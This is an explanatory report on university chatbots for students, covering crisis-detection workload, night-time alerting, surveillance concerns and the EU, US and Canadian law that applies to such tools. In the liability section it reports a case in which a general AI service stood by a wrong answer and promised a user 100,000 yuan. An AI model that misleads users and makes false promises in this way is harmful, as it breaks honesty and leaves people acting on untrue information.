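A banner costs almost nothing when it appears by mistake, so the software can show it at the slightest sign of trouble. An alert to staff costs time and exposes what the student wrote, and real crises are rare. Suppose students have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 20 of them involve a real crisis. A detector catches 90 percent of the crises and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other conversations:

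0.90 × 20 = 18 real crises flagged, and 2 missed

0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 false flags

Staff receive about 218 flags, of which 8 percent are real crises. The detector correctly classifies 98 percent of ordinary conversations, but the other 2 percent produce most of the flags because there are 499 ordinary conversations for every crisis.

At 15 minutes each, the flags would take about 55 hours a month, roughly a third of a full-time job, which many universities could afford. Timing is the harder problem. One chatbot supplier reports that 39 percent of demand comes outside office hours. If the same share of flags did, staff would receive nearly three a day in the evening, at night or in the early morning, and about seven a month would be real crises. A counselor who reads flags only from nine to five would see those crises hours late.

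The share of a detector's flags that are real crises depends on how common crises are in the chatbot's conversations. In a fee chatbot with only 2 crises in 10,000 conversations, fewer than one flag in 100 would be a real crisis. In a check-in chatbot with 200 crises in the same number of conversations, nearly half would be. Until a university has estimated how often crises occur in its own conversations, it can therefore learn little about the workload from a supplier's claim that a detector catches 90 percent of crises.

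Managers might respond to the two missed crises by making the detector more sensitive. The table compares the original detector with two alternatives, whose error rates are also invented for illustration:

| Detector | Real crises flagged | Missed | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
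| The same, plus a second check that keeps 95% of real flags and 20% of false ones | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |

The more sensitive detector finds one more crisis and adds about 300 false flags, which take 75 hours of staff time to review. If an hour of staff time costs $40, the extra work costs $3,000, a small price if it prevents a death. Cowling and Crawford accept this trade because they want triggers that err on the side of caution. But the benefit depends on staff reading the 518th flag as carefully as the first. If tired reviewers dismissed one in ten of the real flags, they would act on about 17 crises, fewer than the 18 they would have found by reading the shorter list carefully. A university should make its detector more sensitive only if it also has the staff to read the extra flags properly.

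A second check can reduce false flags. In Ash's separate software, a quick first step flags anything potentially relevant, and a slower language model then discards most of the false flags. In the table, this arrangement finds as many crises as the original detector with half the false flags. The benefit would be smaller if the second step tended to discard the same subtle messages that human readers find hard to judge.

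False flags also burden the students concerned. On its crisis page, Western tells worried families that they can ask for a "wellness check", in which a constable visits the student at home. If a university sent a constable after every flag, 200 students a month who were in no danger would receive a visit. A trained person should first read the flagged conversation and contact the student.

### Who answers at night

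EdSurge describes how a counselor at Interlachen Jr.-Sr. High School in Florida followed up a "severe" alert about an eighth-grader from Alongside, a service in which pupils talk about their problems with an AI llama called Kiwi. The counselor, Brittani Phillips, received the alert at about 7 p.m. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother to find out how vulnerable he was, and also called the police. He is now in ninth grade, though nobody can know what would have happened without the alert. Phillips believes the episode built trust with his family.

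This arrangement is much better than Western's rules at making sure a person is told. Phillips knew the pupil's school, could reach a parent and had the authority to act. But it relies on one counselor checking her phone in the evening. Western's contacts include helplines staffed at three in the morning, though nobody on campus would learn that the student needed them. A university could combine the two by sending urgent alerts to a rota of trained staff or a contracted crisis service at night, and giving the student a helpline number in the meantime. It would be less free than a school to call parents because most of its students are adults.

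One person can manage the number of alerts in the Florida case. By February of the school year, Phillips had counted 19 severe alerts among 393 active users, and some pupils had triggered more than one. At the same rate, a university with 20,000 active users would have had nearly 970. This estimate shows why a university can't simply copy a system built around one counselor, though twelve-year-olds and undergraduates differ too much for it to be a forecast.

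Some alerts are false. Phillips says that boys occasionally type that a relative has hurt them just to see whether she will follow up. Software would struggle to recognize these tests, and even a counselor who suspects a joke can't safely ignore the alert.

### Finding the crises nobody flagged

Phillips sees the alerts, but a detector raises none for the cases it misses. Alongside says that clinicians monitor the content its AI produces. They could find missed cases this way if they also read chats that raised no alert, but a random sample of those chats would probably not include such rare cases. In the example above, a reviewer who read 500 of the roughly 9,780 unflagged conversations would have a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the two missed crises.

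Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to narrow the search. It checked 20,000 real conversations, from Ash users who had agreed to this use of their data, four times each for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own detector had not. They found no cases of suicide risk where the user was left without crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of self-harm that had brought no crisis response. The paper reports that these three made up 0.38 percent of the conversations the model had flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790.

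The count of three misses is a minimum, because no psychologist saw the conversations that both programs overlooked, and for half of the sample the model had to mark a conversation in at least three of its four readings before anyone checked it. The method is still a good one for universities. A counseling center could remove the names from a month of conversations, run a second detector over them, and have two counselors read the ones on which the detectors disagreed.

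### Help or surveillance

In check-ins at the start of the spring 2026 term, 33 percent of students at both the University of Hawaiʻi's community colleges and its four-year campuses said they felt nervous or overwhelmed, according to Maui Now's *AI chatbots help UH students reach academic success*. At the community colleges, 47 percent felt good about the term, compared with 39 percent at the four-year campuses. Forty percent of students chose academics as the area where they needed the most support, followed by finances, wellness and engagement.

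These percentages describe only the students who answered, and about half had engaged with the chatbots. A low mood can't be a crisis flag by itself, because if a third of students feel nervous or overwhelmed in an ordinary January, staff can't call them all, and many probably need a tutor or help with money more than a counselor. The mood figures are more useful for deciding how many tutoring or financial aid appointments to offer.

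The best argument for check-ins is that some students in serious trouble will never ask for help. A student who is too low to book an appointment may still answer a text. Others doubt that their problem is serious enough, or find it easier to confide in a program than in a counselor face to face. Kieran Phelan, a senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, writes in HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026) that students look elsewhere when campus services are hard to reach, and cites a survey in which around 15 percent of students used AI for companionship, advice or loneliness. A university won't know if a student tells an outside chatbot that she wants to die. But if the university asks how she is through its own chatbot and nobody reads a reply like that, it would find it very hard to justify having asked.

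Opponents reply that students who know staff are watching will say less, and that those with the most to lose will go quiet first. An international student may worry about her visa, and a student with depression may fear that the university will send her home. Their silence wouldn't show up in the flag counts, so a university could report thousands of successful interventions while driving away the students who most needed help. Monitoring also changes how staff see students. One bad week puts a student on a list, and the 200 people falsely flagged never asked anyone to assess their risk. Cowling and Crawford, who support limited use of chatbots, accept that the same behavior can feel welcoming to some students and "surveillant" to others.

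The evidence for this deterrent effect is weak. Gizmodo quotes a writer's account of a Dutch study in which teenagers monitored by their parents were more secretive and less likely to ask for help, but parents may be more likely to monitor a child who already hides things. The evidence for check-ins is no stronger, because counts of flags and a counselor's story about one boy don't show how many students would have found help anyway.

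The objection seems much stronger against scanning than against check-ins. A student who gets a text asking how she is coping can see what the university wants to know and can ignore the message, whereas a student who asks a tutoring chatbot about regression hasn't agreed to an assessment of her mental state. A tutoring chatbot could reasonably show crisis contacts freely but alert staff only when a message suggests immediate danger or the student asks for someone to call her.

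A university could test whether alerts deter students from disclosing problems by randomly assigning students to one of two check-in policies and telling each group clearly how its policy works. Staff would see every flagged reply under the first policy, but under the second they would see a reply only if the student agreed or seemed to be in immediate danger. Both groups would get the same crisis contacts. If students under the second policy disclosed more and reached counseling at least as often, the broader alerts would be hard to justify.

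### What students expect

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking university students what they think happens to their messages to a campus chatbot. Boys at a Florida school type false reports to see if anyone responds, which suggests that some pupils don't know what happens to theirs, even though the school's counselor tells them that chats are confidential "until they can't be".

Students may misjudge whether anyone reads their chats. A student who believes the chat is private may feel betrayed if the dean's office calls the next morning, and she may never confide in the university again. It is more dangerous for her to believe that someone is reading when no one is, because she may wait for help that isn't coming. Western's notice that conversations "may be logged" does nothing to prevent that mistake.

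The chatbot should tell a student in distress whether anyone at the university will see her message, in the same reply that gives the crisis line, rather than rely on a privacy page she saw in September. If the university has nobody on duty, the chatbot could tell her that no one there will see her message tonight and that the helpline is staffed now. If the university has a night rota, the chatbot could tell her who will call and roughly when. The university would then have to decide who makes that call.

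## What the law requires of universities and their suppliers

Most of the rules that apply to student-facing chatbots come from laws written for other things, such as exam software, companion apps or student files. A university therefore has to work out which laws cover each of its tools. A chatbot that answers questions about fees and one that checks in with students can fall under different laws, even if the same company supplies both.

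### Is the chatbot high-risk in the European Union?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows most AI tools but attaches extra duties to those it classes as high-risk. A list called Annex III names the uses that count. Point 3 of the list covers education and includes AI systems that:

- decide who gets into an institution, or assign people to institutions or courses
- evaluate what students have learned
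- assess what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- monitor students for prohibited behavior during tests

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the use its provider (usually the developer) intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for comment, explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A program that recommends which mathematics class each new student should enter is high-risk even if an advisor approves every recommendation. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

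One example in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* is a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about requirements, programs and how to apply. It isn't high-risk, because it gives general information and can't materially influence an admissions decision. The University of Pardubice's planned chatbot for applicants seems to fit this description.

The same reasoning should apply to an advising chatbot that tells enrolled students when fees are due. The classification depends on what the tool is for, and Annex III doesn't list answering questions about deadlines, even though a student given the wrong date could lose her place in a class.

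The Commission treats software as high-risk if it assesses a student's eligibility for a scholarship from income, expenses and family size. An advising chatbot is therefore high-risk if it asks about a student's family income and decides whether she qualifies for a grant, but not if it only explains the grant's rules. A chatbot that only estimates her chances is harder to classify, especially if students who get a low estimate don't apply.

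The law is less clear about course recommendations. The Commission places tools that suggest courses based on a student's interests and career goals outside the high-risk category, because they help students and aren't meant for institutions to use. A university's advising chatbot does the same job, but the university provides it, so that reasoning doesn't fully apply. Tools that assign students to courses, or tell educators whether a student belongs in a beginner or an advanced class, are high-risk.

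A chatbot that suggests three electives and leaves the choice to the student is therefore probably not high-risk. One that tells her she isn't ready for calculus is more likely to be, because it has assessed her level and she may treat the university's advice as a decision, even though nobody has assigned her to a lower class.

Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A chatbot that used a student's transcript to predict how she would do in calculus would be profiling her.

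Point 3 of the Act's list covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An algebra chatbot that picks the next problem after a wrong answer arguably does that. But the European Commission's guidelines limit this category to evaluations that affect grades or academic standing, and exclude tutoring systems that give feedback or adjust the difficulty. The distinction is sensible, but the guidelines are still a draft, and a court could read the Act differently.

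An instructor could also unintentionally make a tutoring chatbot high-risk by using its reports for grading. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a learning assistant whose reports on students' strengths and weaknesses inform the teacher's grades. If a supplier sold a chatbot only for practice and the university began using its reports this way, the university could take on the provider's legal duties under the Act.

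| Chatbot | Likely status under the draft guidelines | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about fees and deadlines | Not high-risk | Assessing eligibility for a scholarship |
| Suggests courses to a student | Probably not high-risk | Assigning her to courses, or recommending her level to staff |
| Gives hints on practice problems | Not high-risk | Reports that inform her grades |
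| Asks students how they are | Probably not high-risk | Deciding which students get emergency help first |

The last row is an inference from two parts of Annex III. The Commission says software that alerts staff to bullying or harassment outside tests doesn't fall under the rule on exam monitoring. But another entry there covers AI that sets priorities for emergency services, so a university should check that entry before letting a check-in chatbot decide whom a campus officer visits first.

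The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027. From then on, a university that uses a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected students that it is being used, among other duties.

Article 50 applies whatever the chatbot's risk class. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A university that builds its own chatbot is the provider. The University of Iowa's recommended greeting, "your HR virtual assistant", would be a good start, though adding "AI" would be safer. A text message from a mascot with a first name is riskier, since a student might think a member of staff is typing.

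### May software read a student's mood?

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, the ban would cover a check-in chatbot that marked "I'm barely coping" as distress.

The ban on emotion recognition probably doesn't cover systems that analyse only text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the same limit to the ban. Under them, the ban covers analysis of how a person types but not of written text. However, Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, doesn't mention biometric data, and only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

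A supplier could bring its software under the ban by adding a small feature. If students could answer a check-in with a voice message and the software scored how sad they sounded, the university would have to rely on the exception for medical or safety reasons. That exception fits a suicide alert much better than a weekly chart of campus mood.

### Does the chatbot need a crisis protocol in the United States?

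In the United States, the rules for university chatbots come mainly from the states. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A university with online students in many states could therefore face several different rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes, as well as certain video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

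The law almost certainly doesn't cover a registration chatbot that answers questions about deadlines, because it does what a customer service desk does. But the exemption is for chatbots used only for customer service. If the university also had the chatbot ask students every week whether they felt lonely, the university could no longer rely on the exemption and would have to argue that the chatbot didn't meet the law's definition in the first place.

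A check-in chatbot is much harder to classify. It has a persona, contacts the same student all year and asks about her feelings, none of which is customer service. The university could reply that a scheduled text and a link to the counseling center don't amount to a relationship, particularly if the chatbot sends only approved answers. It could also point out that the tool is meant to connect students with staff, but that argument is weak if the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims is right that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it meets the definition.

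Public universities may have another defense, because the law applies to a "person" who offers a companion chatbot platform and doesn't specify whether that includes a state institution. Relying on this would be unwise, since the supplier may be an operator too and complying costs little. An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish its details online. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it isn't one.

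The law doesn't require anyone at the university to see the student's message. A banner with a crisis line number would satisfy the referral rule, even if nobody read the conversation for days.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These counts will be no easier to interpret than the flags in Hawaiʻi. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

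### The newer chatbot laws

California added a second law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). It protects children, which matters to universities because some first-year students are 17. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027.

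California's companion chatbot law partly exempts universities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June version of the bill that excluded colleges offering a companion chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings". The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* confirms that the signed law excludes certain educational chatbots. The June wording didn't mention the college's supplier, and a text that a student receives in bed at midnight may not count as use in an educational setting.

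The exemption also doesn't seem to cover the older law's crisis protocol. SB 1119 removes that law's special duties toward minors, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), but LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists no change to the section that defines an operator. A college could therefore be exempt from the new rules on children and still need a crisis protocol for students of every age.

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also protects only minors but covers far more software. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), it applies to generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not it is marketed as a companion. It excludes customer service and technical assistance tools that meet certain conditions.

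Such a system must not ask users under 18 about emotions beyond what it needs to answer their message. It also must not use what they said about their mental health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A generative check-in chatbot that asked a 17-year-old "Are you still feeling anxious?" a week after she mentioned anxiety would seem to break both rules. A chatbot that sends only approved answers might fall outside the law because it doesn't generate text.

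The rule on memory protects a teenager from a program that exploits what she confides in it, but it could also stop a chatbot from connecting hints of suicide that she makes on three different nights. A separate detector that alerted staff without changing the chatbot's replies might be lawful, but a university would need legal advice before relying on that distinction.

New York's 2025 law on AI companions refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and send unsolicited prompts. California's definition doesn't, which makes it slightly broader, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A check-in chatbot sends unsolicited prompts, so the New York law may cover it.

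Oregon's SB 1546, also passed in 2026, is closer to California's older law. It requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue if a violation harms them. Unlike New York's new law, it covers adults as well as minors.

### Where support becomes therapy

Three states passed laws in 2025 that limit the use of AI in mental health care. These laws matter most to universities that want their chatbots to do more than give students phone numbers to call for help.

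Illinois has the strictest of the three. Its HB 1806 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals can use AI for paperwork but can't let it talk to clients therapeutically. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat "or improve" a person's mental health. A chatbot that asks an Illinois student how she is coping and gives her the counseling center's number is probably legal, but one that leads her through a series of exercises for anxiety is much more likely to break the law.

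Nevada's AB 406 bars suppliers from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. It also bars public schools from using AI to do a counselor's job, but that rule doesn't apply to universities. Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what suppliers can do with users' data.

Western University's instruction to show empathy without attempting therapy would fit all three laws reasonably well, although it is a Canadian rule.

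### Who may read the chats?

In the United States, the main law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It protects education records, which are records that relate directly to a student and that a university, or someone acting for it, maintains. A stored chat linked to a student's name or phone number almost certainly qualifies, even on a supplier's server, but an anonymous question typed into a public website generally doesn't.

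Under FERPA, a university normally needs a student's written consent to disclose her records, but there are broad exceptions. One lets staff read them if they have a legitimate educational interest, under criteria that the university publishes each year. A financial aid officer answering an escalated question about a grant clearly has such an interest, but a professor who is curious about a student's check-in replies doesn't. Instructors probably have one in the chats of a tutoring tool they run, so it is up to universities to decide whether instructors' access would discourage students from asking questions.

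A supplier can receive records without consent if it does work that the university's own employees would otherwise do. The university must keep direct control over how the supplier uses and maintains the records, and the supplier can't use them for other purposes. A contract that let the supplier study students' messages for its own products would be hard to reconcile with these limits.

FERPA permits a university to share what a student wrote with people who can protect her, including her parents or the police, when there is a significant threat to someone's health or safety. It doesn't require staff to look for threats.

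Two limits of FERPA would probably surprise students. Records that a counselor makes only for treatment have special status, but a chat doesn't gain that status just because a student mentions depression in it. A university can also hand over education records in response to a valid subpoena, usually after trying to notify the student. It would have less to hand over if it kept its chatbot from asking about immigration status and, where the law allows, deleted messages about it early.

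The US Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue under FERPA. California will give them a way to act against suppliers when the higher education rules in its AB 1159 take effect on July 1, 2027. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) explains that the law bars education technology companies from training AI on identifiable student data and sharply limits how they can collect, use, keep or share information about immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity and reproductive health. The organization sponsored the bill, so its account is favorable.

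AB 1159 imposes duties on companies, not universities. The duties apply to a product if the company knows it serves educational purposes and designed or marketed it for that use. A tutoring chatbot sold to colleges clearly qualifies, but an ordinary consumer assistant on a student's own phone may not, so a student who uses one instead of the campus tool could lose these protections.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter default, because the university needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including reading a chat. The university must also collect only the data it needs, delete them when it no longer needs them, and tell students who receives them. A notice that chats "may be logged" would be too vague if counselors or instructors could read them. Students can also ask for a copy of their data. The supplier normally acts on the university's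 instructions under a written contract.

The law gives extra protection to messages about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, so a university needs a further justification to process them, such as the student's explicit consent. Protecting someone's life is another justification, but only if the person can't give consent, so it might cover a student who has collapsed but not routine scanning of everyone's messages. A university would almost certainly have to formally assess the risks to students' privacy before launching a check-in chatbot that looked for signs of distress in thousands of them.

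The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If a chatbot refused a student a grant, she would normally be entitled to have a person review the decision. The European Commission expects this issue to arise with many of the systems in the AI Act's education category, because they profile students.

### Does telling a chatbot count as telling the university?

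Suppose a student tells an American university's chatbot that a teaching assistant keeps sending her sexual messages. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, requires the university to respond to sexual harassment once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The current rules, from 2020, apply again because a federal court struck down their 2024 replacement in January 2025.

A university has actual knowledge when a report reaches its Title IX coordinator or an official with authority to take corrective measures. A student can report at any hour, in person, by phone, by email or by any other means that reaches the coordinator. A chatbot is neither, so a message to it that no one reads probably doesn't give the university actual knowledge.

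The route that her message takes is therefore decisive:

- If the software emails the conversation to the Title IX coordinator, the university very probably has notice.
- If an academic advisor reads it, the university may not have notice under the federal rules, because being told to pass reports on doesn't give an employee authority to correct the problem. Many universities require staff to pass them on anyway.
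- If only the accused teaching assistant reads it, the university doesn't have notice.
- If the university's website tells students to report harassment through the chatbot and no one forwards the messages, she has a good argument that the university received her report through a channel it chose. No court appears to have decided such a case.

Universities shouldn't rely on the difference between messaging a chatbot and giving the university notice, because a student who has described harassment to an official chatbot may reasonably believe that she has reported it. The chatbot should tell her plainly that she hasn't, and offer to send the report or connect her with a confidential service. Once the coordinator has the report, the university must contact her promptly and offer support, but she can still decide whether to file a formal complaint.

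### Who answers for a wrong reply?

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, the airline's website chatbot told him that he could buy tickets at the normal price and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

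Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the company was responsible for everything on it. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement carelessly
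- the customer reasonably relied on it
- the reliance caused a loss

The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The argument also applies to refund deadlines. Suppose a university's chatbot gives September 20 as the last day to drop chemistry with a refund, but links to a page that gives September 15. A student drops the course on September 18 and loses $800. On the tribunal's reasoning, the link wouldn't excuse the university. She would still have to prove what the chatbot told her, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. A student may not think to save the reply, which is another reason for universities to keep records.

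The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case about university information. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general AI service about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When he challenged the answer, the service's replies defended it and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan, and the court rejected his claim in a ruling made public in January 2026.

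The court held that an AI program can't make a promise of its own and that this program's offer didn't bind the company. It also held that the company would be liable only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and Liang hadn't shown that the wrong answer caused him any real loss.

Although the two rulings had different results, both depended on whether the organization took reasonable care and whether the answer caused a loss. Air Canada was describing its own policy, which it could easily have checked, whereas the Chinese company was answering questions about an institution it didn't run. A university whose chatbot answers questions about its own fees is in much the same position as the airline. Its position would be even weaker if its logs showed that staff had seen the same error a month earlier and not corrected it.

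Neither case decides what a university owes its students. The British Columbia tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but didn't produce the relevant part, so the decision doesn't show whether a clear warning to confirm dates with the registrar would protect a university. The Hangzhou ruling concerned the company behind a general AI service, and the university that Liang asked about wasn't responsible for the answer.

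Both claims were also for small sums. A student who missed a visa deadline or graduated a year late would lose much more, and the loss would be harder to calculate. A court would also look more closely at whether she should have asked a person. In the United States, state universities may be immune from some claims for damages.

If Pardubice's contract with its supplier makes the supplier pay for errors in the software, the university could recover money it had paid to a student. But the student didn't sign that contract, so it wouldn't normally stop her from claiming against the university.
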